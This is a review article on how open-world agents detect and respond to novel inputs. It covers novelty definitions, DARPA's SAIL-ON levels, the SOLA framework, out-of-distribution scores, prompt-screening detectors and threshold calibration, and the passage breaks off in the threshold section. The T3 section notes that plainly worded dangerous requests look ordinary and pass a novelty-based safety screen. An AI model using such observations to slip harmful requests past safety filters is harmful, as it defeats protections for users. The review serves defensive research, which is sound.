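# Novelty detection and response in open-world agents: recognising unfamiliar inputs, describing them, and deciding what to do when several arrive at once

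## What counts as unfamiliar, and what an agent must do about it

An open-world agent is a program or robot that must work in surroundings its makers could not fully describe in advance. It will eventually meet an object, event or command that its training did not cover. Researchers call this a novelty, and they study how an agent can notice it, work out roughly what it is, choose an action, and learn enough to recognise it next time. Most methods for noticing novelties come from machine learning, while many of those for reacting to them come from the older fields of automated planning and fault diagnosis.

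Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, traces the theme through two presidential addresses to the AAAI, the main American society for AI research. In 2008, Eric Horvitz described the open world as a complex one that calls for sensing, learning and reasoning together. Dietterich's own address, in 2016, described a world with unknown failure modes and with categories and behaviours that no one has modelled.

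*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that greets guests in a hotel lobby, a simple example that illustrates most of the ideas here. Greeting guests is the robot's performance task, the job by which everything else has to be judged. When John, whom it has learned to recognise, comes in, the robot greets him by name. When a stranger named David comes in, it should notice that it does not know him, welcome him, ask his name and take some pictures of him, so that it can greet him by name the next morning.

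### Closed and open worlds

Liu and colleagues define the difference between a closed and an open world using two sets. Y_tr is the set of classes in the training data, and Y_tst is the set of classes that appear in use. Classical machine learning makes the closed-world assumption, Y_tst ⊆ Y_tr, which means that everything the system encounters belongs to a class it was trained on. In an open world, Y_tst − Y_tr ≠ ∅, so at least one class appears that was not in the training data. If the robot has learned to recognise only John and then meets David, David is in Y_tst but not in Y_tr. A classifier built on the closed-world assumption cannot answer "none of these", so it will identify David as John.

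Open-world learning, in their terms, adds two tasks to ordinary classification. The system must detect instances that belong to no known class and, once people have labelled them, learn the new classes without losing the old ones. Machine-learning researchers usually call such instances out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

### Novel, rare, drifted or merely out of place

Novelty is always relative to an agent. David is new to the robot but not to the receptionist who took his booking. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of supermarket self-checkout machines, which were new to shoppers in the early 2000s but hardly are now.

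Rarity alone does not make an input novel. Liu and colleagues count an outlier as novel only if it is also unknown. A chief executive's salary, for example, lies far outside the main cluster of salaries in a company, but it is not novel because everybody knows that chief executives earn more. Liu and colleagues treat an anomaly as an outlier or a one-off that never recurs. An anomaly may be technically novel and still not deserve a class of its own.

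Data drift is harder to distinguish from novelty. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same work, describes three standard kinds of drift. Here x is an input and y is its class, and the lobby examples are invented.

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The hotel fits dimmer lamps, so every face looks different, but each face still belongs to the same person.
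- Prior probability shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. In August the regular guests stay away and tourists fill the lobby.
- Concept drift: P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. The grey jacket that used to mark a porter now marks a security guard.

None of these needs a new class, which is what Liu and colleagues mean by novelty. The distinction is less sharp than the formulas suggest, though. Suppose a system has a class "animal", learned from dogs and chickens, and a tiger appears. Its designers can label the tiger "animal" and call the change covariate shift, or they can add a new class. The tiger is new to the system either way, and the right choice depends on the application. A system that counts animals can group tigers with dogs and chickens, but one that protects the chickens needs a separate class for tigers.

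The tiger is what Liu and colleagues call an absolute novelty, because the agent has never seen one and it is new wherever it appears. A deer in a crowded city street is a contextual novelty. The agent knows both deer and streets, but the probability P(x|Q) of meeting x (the deer) in context Q (the street) is very low. In the 2021 version of their work, Liu and colleagues called such an event a surprise and held that a thing seen before is not novel; in the version a year later, they counted surprise as a second type of novelty. The later usage seems better for an agent with a job to do, since a car has to brake for the deer under either definition. It also requires a more capable detector, because one that only compares each object with the known classes will recognise the deer and raise no alarm.

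### Novelty in the world, in the observation and in the agent

Class sets cannot describe a floor that has become slippery, and they leave out whether the agent can perceive the change. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues built a more general definition in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, a 2021 conference paper. It starts from the state of the world, w, and a perceptual operator P that turns this state into an observation, x = P(w). The agent never has access to w. The definition also uses a record E of every world state that the agent has been through. This record belongs to an imagined oracle, an outside observer who knows the truth, and is distinct from the agent's memory.

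Two functions then measure dissimilarity, D_w between states of the world and D_o between what the agent can observe of them. Both depend on the task, and each has a threshold. For a new state w′ this gives three definitions:

- World novelty: w′ is too dissimilar from everything on record, that is, the minimum of D_w(w, w′) over all w in E exceeds δ_w.
- Observation novelty: the same test on what the agent can perceive, with the minimum of D_o(w, w′) above δ_o.
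- Agent novelty: the agent's own recognition function cannot match x to any of its internal states, or matches it to a state reserved for novel inputs.

The three do not always agree, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations. The lobby examples here are constructed. In a unanimous novelty, David walks in, the camera delivers an unfamiliar face, and the robot flags it. In an imperceptible novelty, John's identical twin walks in, and nothing in the picture differs from John. In a faux novelty, a transmission fault garbles the picture of an empty lobby that the robot has watched for months, but the world has not changed. In an ignored novelty, the camera shows David clearly, but the robot greets him as John and notices nothing unusual.

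Boult and colleagues use a separate measurement, regret, to determine whether a novelty matters. Regret is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action open to it, R(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) − ℓ(x, a*). Observation regret is based on what could be observed, and world regret is based on the truth, which only the oracle knows. A novelty with minimal effect on regret is called managed, and one for which world regret and observation regret differ significantly is called a nuisance. A change that is distracting but makes no difference to the job is therefore a managed novelty, not a nuisance. John's twin is a nuisance because "Hi John" was the best possible greeting given the picture but a blunder given the truth. Boult and colleagues advise test designers to avoid such cases or at least account for them in the scoring, since otherwise an agent loses marks for missing something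 it could not have observed.

Boult and colleagues tried the definitions on CartPole, a standard toy problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on top within 12 degrees of upright. The world state includes gravity, masses, the length of the pole and the force of each push, but the agent observes only the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. To measure novelty, they used prediction error. Starting from the same observed state and action, they compared the next observation the familiar world would produce with the one the altered world produced, squared the difference and averaged it. Plain distance between two states would be a poor measure because it changes with the units and would count the same world with a different starting angle as new.

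They then put a near-optimal agent that never adapts into altered worlds. The further the force of its push was from the value it assumed, the worse its predictions became, but over a wide range its performance did not suffer. Reasonable changes to gravity or the length of the pole did no harm either. A steady sideways force on the cart did reduce performance, and a stronger force reduced it more. Once that force exceeded the agent's own push, no policy could have kept the pole up. The likely reason for the difference is that the agent only chooses between left and right. A wrong estimate of its push usually doesn't change that choice, while a sideways force can reverse it. CartPole is a very small world that this agent could simulate almost perfectly, so the numbers will not carry over to a hotel or a road. But in those settings too, how unfamiliar a change is and how much it harms performance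 are different quantities, so an agent that measures only unfamiliarity will sometimes raise an alarm about a harmless change.

Boult and colleagues also distinguish novelty from drift differently. If the description of the world includes how often things occur, a change in those frequencies can be a world novelty even when no new object appears. The August tourists could therefore count as novel under these definitions, but not under Liu and colleagues' class sets, unless the robot has to know each tourist by name.

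### Kinds of change: Langley's agenda and the SAIL-ON levels

A dissimilarity test can show whether a given state is novel, but anyone building or examining an agent also needs a list of what might change. Langley (2019) proposed such a list in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, as part of a research agenda. His example is an unmanned underwater vehicle with reliable expertise for shallow coastal water. When it enters a new region, kelp fouls its propellers, currents drag it off course and, near a volcanic vent, chemical reactions degrade its batteries.

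Langley's problem concerns an agent whose expertise works acceptably in a certain range of environments. The agent has limited experience in an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have made its performance worse. It has to find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise will make performance acceptable again. Langley thinks this takes four components. A performance element pursues the goals, a monitoring element compares observations with expectations, a diagnostic element proposes and weighs causes, and a repair element corrects only the piece of knowledge at fault. If a vehicle at sea veers to the right, for instance, the cause may be a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and the right repair depends on which it is. He rules out relearning everything from the start because reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, needs millions of runs, far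 more than the vehicle can make.

Langley sorts the possible changes into four families:

- changes to space and its fields, such as the viscosity of the water;
- changes to structures, such as new kinds of object;
- changes to processes, such as a different turning speed;
- changes to constraints, such as natural laws, goals and social norms.

Boult and colleagues object that any theory built this way must be incomplete, because a set of worlds plus a list of transformations between them is, by definition, a closed world. The objection seems logically sound, but it matters less in practice. A tester has to construct some novelties in any case, and the important requirement is that the agent's developers cannot anticipate them.

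The largest programme on the subject was based on that separation. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, published its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, in March 2019. In it, DARPA criticised researchers for inventing the novelties on which they tested their own solutions, so it assigned the novelty generators to one group of teams and the agents to another. It preferred unpredictable generators to a large stock of prepared situations, and planned three phases over 42 months. Work began in November 2019, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), and DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists the programme as complete.

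DARPA defined novelty as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions" about agents, the environment or their interactions. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) calls this a good definition that covers a very broad space. The programme divided that space into a hierarchy of levels. Langley reports that the first version had nine varieties, with object classes, object attributes and representations as separate entries. A working group in the programme later settled on eight levels and let classes, attributes and representations vary within each. The table follows the definitions in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023); the lobby examples are invented.

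| Level | What is new | Example for the greeting robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without a will of their own | An unfamiliar type of luggage trolley |
| 2. Agents | Beings or machines that act on purpose | Another firm's delivery robot |
| 3. Actions | Behaviour of other agents | Guests check in by holding a phone to a pillar |
| 4. Relations | Static relationships between several entities | The reception desk now stands beside the lifts |
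| 5. Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Porters take the guests' luggage at the kerb |
| 6. Rules | Constraints on everything in the domain | Silence in the lobby after ten at night |
| 7. Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | People come in to vote, because the lobby is a polling station |
| 8. Events | Changes that no agent directly caused | A power cut |

Papers don't all use the same names for the levels. Gamage and colleagues, for example, use the same hierarchy but call level 6 "environments". Papers also differ on how cleanly the levels divide novelties. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) reports that the levels were meant to be mutually exclusive, while *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) notes that some novelties fit several levels and that the hierarchy may not cover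 everything. Loaded dice in a board game are one hard case. *Generating Novelty* places them under new classes of object but questions whether they are really an unseen class, since they differ from other dice only in how they fall.

The level numbers also do not reliably indicate difficulty. Each level has easy and hard cases, though higher levels may require a richer model of the world. The hierarchy is most useful as a checklist. It shows how little object recognition covers, since a detector of unfamiliar objects addresses only level 1 and part of level 2.

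### From noticing to learning: the SOLA architecture

In *AI Autonomy*, Liu and colleagues propose SOLA (Self-initiated Open-world continual Learning and Adaptation), a framework for what an agent should do once something counts as novel under the definitions above. "Self-initiated" means that the agent starts learning on its own after deployment, without an engineer. SOLA has eight sub-systems: a learner, a knowledge base, the model that the learner produces, and modules for relevance, characterisation, adaptation, risk and interaction. The 2021 version had only four components, with no separate module for relevance or risk.

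In the lobby the work goes roughly as follows.

1. Detect. The model compares what the camera shows with everyone it has learned and flags whatever matches nobody.
2. Judge relevance. A new armchair is novel, but the robot has no business greeting furniture and should ignore it. It also ignores a person without luggage, who is probably there to deliver something.
3. Characterise. Using the knowledge base, the robot describes the novelty in terms of what it already knows: a person with luggage, so presumably a new guest, or something that looks like a dog.
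4. Assess risk. A regular guest whom the robot treats as a stranger may write a bad review. In a self-driving car the same kind of mistake can kill.
5. Respond. The adaptation module, a planner, turns the description into actions. For a new guest it asks the name, and for the apparent dog it notifies an employee.
6. Learn. The guest's answer, "David", becomes the label for the pictures that the robot has just taken, and the learner adds him as a new class without retraining on the old ones.

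A characterisation c and a response r form a pair (c, r), where r may be to do nothing. If the robot cannot characterise the novelty, it falls back on a low-risk default response. This default must suit the task. The greeting robot can safely do nothing, but a car's default is to slow down or stop, because doing nothing at speed can be deadly.

The process is less tidy than the numbered order suggests. Most links between the sub-systems run both ways, and the relevance check needs some characterisation first, because the robot cannot dismiss the armchair before it has some idea that the thing is inanimate. The process also depends on what the agent knew beforehand, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the luggage test fails once the porters in the table start to take bags at the kerb, because every new guest then arrives empty-handed and the robot ignores them all as irrelevant.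 This level 5 novelty disables the module for deciding which novelties deserve attention, and the description of SOLA includes no way to detect the failure.

The greeting robot is an illustration. Liu and colleagues used the framework to build a text interface that learns new ways of phrasing commands, and they say that little work has gone into building complete SOLA agents. The framework is better evidence of which parts such an agent needs than of how well those parts would work together.

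The framework also handles only one novelty at a time. Liu and colleagues discuss simultaneous novelties in a single sentence, which says that responding is harder because the agent must reason over the characteristics of all the novel objects and form an overall plan that prioritises the responses. They give no algorithm for this. Langley had already said that experiments should vary the number of simultaneous changes. In a hypothetical case, David comes through the door just as an unfamiliar dog runs in behind him. SOLA can respond to the guest or to the dog, but it has no method for deciding which comes first, or whether "What is your name, sir?" is still the right thing to say with the dog loose in the lobby.

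## Scoring how far an input lies from what is known

The greeting robot cannot start on any of SOLA's later steps until it has noticed that David is a stranger, and the usual way to notice is to compute a number. This novelty score should be low for people the robot knows and high for everyone else. Liu and colleagues define it class by class. Let h(x) be the embedding of an input x, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents it internally, and let μ_i(x) measure how badly h(x) fits the training examples of class i. The score of a new input x′ is the minimum over all k known classes:

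μ(x′) = min{μ_1(x′), …, μ_k(x′)}

The input counts as novel if this minimum reaches a threshold γ, and the next section discusses how to choose γ. The minimum is the right choice because an input needs to fit only one known class to be familiar. Liu and colleagues do not specify the function μ_i. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores, some of which do not use classes. The main families differ mostly in whether they need a classifier, labelled clusters, a store of examples or a second model.

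### Classifier confidence and energy

The cheapest score needs only the classifier that the agent already has. For each class c the classifier computes a raw output f_c(x), called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c|x) = exp f_c(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a classifier's largest class probability as a measure of familiarity, so that the novelty score is 1 − max_c p(c|x). This adds almost no computation and often works, because the largest probability tends to be slightly lower for unfamiliar inputs. But the probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so a robot that knows only John's face gives every face a 100% probability of being John's.

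Energy, a score from 2020, also uses the size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp f_c(x)

Familiar inputs should have low energy. In a constructed example, the robot knows John and Mary. A clear view of John produces logits of 10 for John and 2 for Mary, and a view of a stranger produces 2 and −6. The gap is 8 in both cases, so the softmax gives John 99.97% each time, and confidence can't be used to distinguish the stranger from John. Energy can, because it is −10.0 for John and higher, at −2.0, for the stranger.

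The weakness of the energy score is that ordinary training does not guarantee small logits for unfamiliar inputs, though they often produce them. Training optimises only the classifier's probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy without changing the probabilities.

### Distance to the nearest known class

A more direct approach measures how far the embedding lies from each class. Plain distance to the class mean ignores the fact that some classes vary more than others, so Liu and colleagues suggest the Mahalanobis distance for classes whose examples follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. With m_i as the mean of class i and Σ_i as its covariance matrix, which records how much the examples spread in each direction, the distance is

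d_i(x) = √((x − m_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − m_i))

When the dimensions are uncorrelated, this is the same as dividing each squared difference by that dimension's variance. A constructed example has two classes in two dimensions and a new input at (3, 2).

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Variances | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Plain distance from (3, 2) | √(3² + 2²) = 3.61 | √(3² + 2²) = 3.61 |
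| Mahalanobis distance from (3, 2) | √(3²/1 + 2²/1) = 3.61 | √(3²/4 + 2²/1) = 2.50 |

The plain distances are equal, but the Mahalanobis distance to B is shorter because members of B vary widely along the first dimension, so the novelty score is 2.50. In a two-dimensional Gaussian class, 95% of members lie within 2.45 of the mean and 99% lie within 3.03. The input is therefore novel at the 95% limit but accepted as a B at the 99% limit. About 4.4% of genuine Bs lie at least this far out, and whether that is rare enough for an alarm depends on how many false alarms the agent can tolerate.

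The same two classes show the problem with using confidence to measure novelty. If A and B are equally common, a perfect classifier gives (3, 2) a 94% probability of being B. An input at (20, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 7 from B, farther than all but about one in 40 billion genuine Bs. The perfect classifier is still practically certain that it is a B, because A is even less likely. Better training would not help, because the classifier already correctly identifies which class is more probable, but its output doesn't show whether either class is plausible.

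*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared plain distance from the mean of the safe texts with Mahalanobis distance, using embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Each distance was evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plain distance reached 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance 0.944.

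A separate covariance matrix for each class is hard to estimate from few examples. For an embedding of 1,024 numbers, each matrix has 524,800 separate entries, far more than a robot can estimate from a few pictures of David. A common remedy is to use one covariance matrix for all classes, but in the example this would ignore the difference in spread between A and B.

### Nearest neighbours

A single mean and covariance describe a class badly when its examples form several groups. Suppose the robot's pictures of John cluster around (−5, 0) when he wears sunglasses and around (5, 0) when he doesn't. The mean is (0, 0), where no picture of John lies. A stranger whose embedding falls on (0, 0) gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the score for the most familiar input possible.

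The nearest-neighbour score avoids this by comparing the input with stored examples:

s_k(x′) = ‖h(x′) − h(x_(k))‖

Here x_(k) is the k-th closest stored example. The score for the unfamiliar input at (0, 0) is about 5. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first protects against a single mislabelled picture. Practitioners usually scale all embeddings to length one first. Then ‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, b)), so ranking by distance is the same as ranking by angle.

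This score needs no class labels and assumes no particular shape for the data distribution, but it requires a representative set of stored examples, time to search them, and a sensible choice of k. It also assigns equal distances the same score everywhere, although a distance that is normal among varied examples may be unusual among very similar ones.

### Likelihood and likelihood ratios

A generative model, one that learns to produce data like its training data, offers what looks like the ideal score. It estimates the probability density p(x) of every input, so −log p(x) should be high for anything unfamiliar. For a language model that produces an output y of L tokens (words or pieces of words) from an input x, the usual version is the average surprise per token, or log-perplexity:

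−(1/L) Σ_l log p(y_l | y_1, …, y_(l−1), x)

Models that estimate the likelihood of an input can give unfamiliar data a high likelihood. In the best-known case, Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019 that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind they were trained on.

Part of the explanation is that the most probable single point can be very untypical. If 1,024 independent numbers are each drawn from a standard bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are zero, about e⁵¹² times higher than at an ordinary draw. Yet almost all draws lie about 32 units away from that point. Ganguly and colleagues found this pattern in the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts, which form a hollow shell around their mean. An input at the centre of the shell would have a very high likelihood but resemble no real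 prompt.

One reply is to test for typicality, that is, to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Another is the likelihood ratio. It uses a second model p_0 with much broader training, and the novelty score becomes

s(x) = log p_0(x) − log p(x)

Subtracting one model's log-likelihood from another's cancels whatever makes an input easy for any model to predict. In a constructed example, a hotel's own language model gives the notice "The lift is out of order" a log-likelihood of −20 and gives "To be or not to be" −15, so by likelihood alone the Hamlet quotation looks more familiar. A general language model gives −30 and −6. Subtracting the hotel model's values from these gives ratio scores of −10 for the notice and +9 for the quotation, which correctly ranks the quotation as less familiar.

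Ganguly and colleagues object that likelihood ratios for language models require running two large models, which takes a great deal of computation, and rely on the assumption that the broader model covers every anomaly. The second problem is more serious for an open-world agent, because if neither model has seen anything like the input, the score is the difference between two unreliable numbers.

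### Scores for text: AP-OOD and Trust the Typical

A language model produces one embedding per token, so it represents a text as a set of embeddings. A method from 2023 averages them and takes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which averaging hides a novelty. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups.

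AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted ones. It learns M directions w_1, …, w_M from familiar texts, and for each direction it gives more weight to the tokens that point that way. With Z as the token embeddings of the text and Z̃ as those of the whole training collection, the distance is

d²(Z, Z̃) = Σ_j (w_jᵀ Z softmax(β Zᵀw_j) − w_jᵀ Z̃ softmax(β Z̃ᵀw_j))²

β sets how much more weight matching tokens get. With β = 0, all tokens count equally, and if there are as many directions w_j as embedding dimensions, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Training leaves the language model unchanged and minimises the distance for familiar texts plus a penalty for short w_j, which stops all the directions from shrinking to zero.

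Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC news articles. They set the threshold so that 95% of BBC articles passed as familiar, then measured the percentage of texts from other sources that also passed. The table gives these percentages, based on embeddings of the input text. Deep SVDD is an older method that learns to map familiar data close to a single centre.

| Method | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (38 publications) | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues | Mean |
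|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99.4 | 88.5 | 51.3 | 3.1 | 60.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 92.2 | 64.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 39.7 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.2 | 36.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 27.8 |
| AP-OOD | 12.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

Every method in the table can distinguish chats from news articles, but only AP-OOD does well at the much harder task of distinguishing CNN articles from BBC ones. Even this small difference can make a summariser fail. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that summarisers trained on BBC articles commonly produced "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

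The result does not carry over to translation from English to French. There, AP-OOD let through an average of 70.4% of foreign texts, compared with 77.1% for the best rival, and this is still far too high for an alarm. Some of these texts, such as a set of news sentences from the same translation competition as the training data, may hardly count as foreign. Perplexity did comparatively well in translation and badly in summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this is because a source sentence tightly constrains its translation, whereas an article has many good summaries, so a model's next-word predictions can be uncertain even when the input is familiar. They also say it is unclear how far success on particular datasets indicates a general ability to detect foreign inputs.

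Ganguly and colleagues apply novelty scores to a different job, screening the prompts that people send to a language model. Their system, T3, learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and treats anything untypical as a possible threat. Three separate encoders turn each prompt into embeddings. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours, and a similar ball around the new prompt. It then computes four measures:

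- precision: whether the new prompt falls inside any reference ball;
- density: how many reference balls it falls inside, relative to k and the number of references;
- recall: the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's own ball;
- coverage: whether there is at least one.

A statistical model of these twelve numbers, fitted to safe prompts alone, gives the final score. In the published formulas, a new prompt's ball extends to its neighbours among the other new prompts, so recall and coverage depend on what else arrives in the same batch. This is awkward for an agent that receives inputs one at a time.

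The error rate here is defined in the opposite direction from the one in AP-OOD. It is the share of safe prompts that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the harmful ones. On OffensEval and Davidson, two collections of offensive posts, T3's rates were 2.0% and 3.5%. Ganguly and colleagues compare these with 75.2% and 61.7% for the safety model DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline. Their own results show lower rates for the commercial Perspective API, 51.7% and 10.7%. T3 still has the lowest rates of the three on both collections, but on Davidson its rate is lower than Perspective's by a factor of three, compared with eighteen for DuoGuard. On a third collection, Civil Comments, Perspective had a lower rate than T3 (14.1% against 17.2%).

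T3 was much less consistent on prompts that ask a model for something dangerous. On the AdvBench collection, it flagged only 15.8% of safe prompts, while the safety model PolyGuard flagged 66.5%. But on XSTest, its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68 depending on the variant, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard. Other systems had the highest AUROC on four of the six attack collections.

The likely reason is that T3 detects unfamiliar writing, which is only sometimes harmful. The safe test prompts came from the same kind of instruction data that T3 had learned from, while the offensive ones were mostly social media posts. A detector could therefore do very well just by telling posts from instructions, and testing it on harmless posts would show whether it was doing so. The dangerous questions in XSTest are short and plainly worded, so little about the writing is unfamiliar. Ganguly and colleagues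 argue that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition because they must deviate from natural language. That seems true of the garbled strings some attackers use, but not of a politely phrased request for poison.

### Images and words: OODBench

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have seen so much of the internet that nobody can list the classes they know. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, therefore ask whether an object fits the picture it appears in, an idea close to the contextual novelty of the deer in the city street. They base their score on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often an image x and a label c go together with how often they would do so by chance:

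PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))]

Nobody can compute this directly, but Lin and colleagues show that an ideally trained image-and-caption matching model's scores would rank the labels for a given image in the same order. They used two such models, CLIP and BLIP-2, on photographs of everyday scenes and streets. A model flags a label that is really in the picture if that label scores below 0.05 or if another label scores higher. The benchmark's hard set contains the about 18,000 object-label pairs that both models flagged, and the simple set contains another 22,000 that only one model flagged.

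Lin and colleagues then asked ten vision-language models whether each object was in the picture, phrasing the question once positively and once negatively. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0% on familiar pairs, 73.4% on the simple set and 65.1% on the hard set, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini's was 91.1%, 71.8% and 63.5%. Telling the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's on the familiar pairs to 78.1%.

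These tests measure the models' answers, and none required a model to say that an object was unfamiliar. They do support the score in one respect, since pairs that two matching models rank low are also hard for ten other models. But the second flagging rule is very broad. If a picture contains several labelled objects, only one can have the highest score, so taken literally the rule flags all the others, even an ordinary chair in the corner of a kitchen. Much of the drop may therefore come from the models overlooking minor objects. The models are also from an older generation, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

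### Known and unknown names inside a language model

All the scores so far come from outside the model's own decision-making. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have found that language models develop something like a novelty score by themselves. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many directions, or features, only a few of which are active at once.

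They asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they computed a separation score:

s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

where f is the share of names of each kind on which the feature is active. The best features worked for all four types of name and sat in the middle layers of the network. One was active on "Michael Joordan" and another on "Michael Jordan". As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-name features were indeed active more often.

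They then changed the features to see whether this affected the model's behaviour. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to answer questions about. The unknown-name feature seems to work by weakening the parts of the network that normally fetch facts about a name. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The artificial push was also about twice the size of the model's normal internal signal, so the experiments are better evidence that the features can control refusal than of how often they do so in ordinary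 use.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) presented related work on Claude. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, the underlying study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that known-entity features suppress this refusal when a name is familiar. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* adds that these features sometimes suppress the refusal wrongly, when the model recognises the name but lacks the fact in question, which would explain some invented answers. A constructed example is a question about what Michael Jordan had for breakfast on a particular Tuesday, since his name is familiar but the answer is not in any training data.

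This mechanism covers only one kind of invented answer. *HalluSAE* (2026) claims to have found separate features for other kinds, such as confusing two entities or changing a number. If this is correct, an agent would need to monitor several signals in addition to the model's internal familiarity signal.

### What no score can settle

Two general objections apply to almost everything above. The first is that no learning method can succeed at OOD detection in general, as Fang and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). The detector learns only from familiar data, but its errors also depend on the unfamiliar data, and the same familiar data are compatible with countless kinds of novelty. In a constructed example, a robot learns the guests' faces in one of two hotels. In the first, strangers look quite unlike the guests, so a generous boundary around each face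 works well, but in the second, strangers are often relatives of the guests, and the same boundary lets them through. The training pictures are identical, so the robot cannot learn from them which boundary to draw. Where novel and familiar inputs overlap completely, as with John's twin, no boundary can separate them.

Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable, but their proof means that any guarantee has to rest on an assumption about what the novelties will be like. Detectors rely on such assumptions whether or not their designers state them. A detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, for example, relies on novelties lying outside ellipses around the known classes.

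The second objection is that the common methods measure the wrong thing. Li and colleagues argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that confidence-based scores measure uncertainty and distance-based scores measure distance in the network's own representation, neither of which is the same as novelty. A blurred picture of John can make a classifier uncertain without being novel. Conversely, a classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate them, and can confidently label an aeroplane a cat if it shares some of those features. They also argued that bigger models and more data do not remove the mismatch, and that generative models have fundamental limits of their own.

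The objection is strongest against classifiers with few classes, because they can discard the most information about an input and still classify it correctly. It applies less strongly to AP-OOD and T3, which use representations from language models and general text encoders. These have to preserve far more about an input than a classifier of cats and dogs does. But both methods still treat distance as novelty, and T3's results on XSTest show how that can go wrong when dangerous inputs look ordinary. A distance score can still be useful if distance and novelty usually agree for the novel inputs the agent will actually meet. AP-OOD's low error rate on CNN articles is good evidence that they agree for a news summariser, but its translation results show that changing the task can be enough to break that agreement.

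## Setting the alarm threshold, for one input and for many

To turn a novelty score into a decision, designers must choose the threshold γ at which the agent raises an alarm. If novelties are rare, even a detector that looks accurate can raise mostly false alarms. For example, an agent might receive 10,000 inputs a day, 10 of them novel, and have a detector that catches 95% of novel inputs but also flags 5% of familiar ones. On an average day, it would raise 9.5 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

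For half of the alarms to be true at the same catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. With about 53 false alarms for every true one, the detector is worth having only if missing a novelty does more harm than 53 false alarms. That may be so for a robot that just takes a second look, but not for a car that brakes sharply every time.

### One input: conformal p-values

To choose a false alarm rate deliberately, designers need to know how high familiar inputs score. They can find out by keeping a calibration set of n familiar examples out of training and scoring them. If S_i is the score of calibration example i and S_new that of the new input, the conformal p-value is

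p = (1 + number of i with S_i ≥ S_new) / (n + 1)

Suppose the robot has 99 calibration pictures of guests it knows, and three of them score at least as high as the face now at the door. Then p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The agent raises an alarm if p is at most a chosen limit α. With α = 0.05, this rule is the same as setting γ just above the fifth-highest calibration score.

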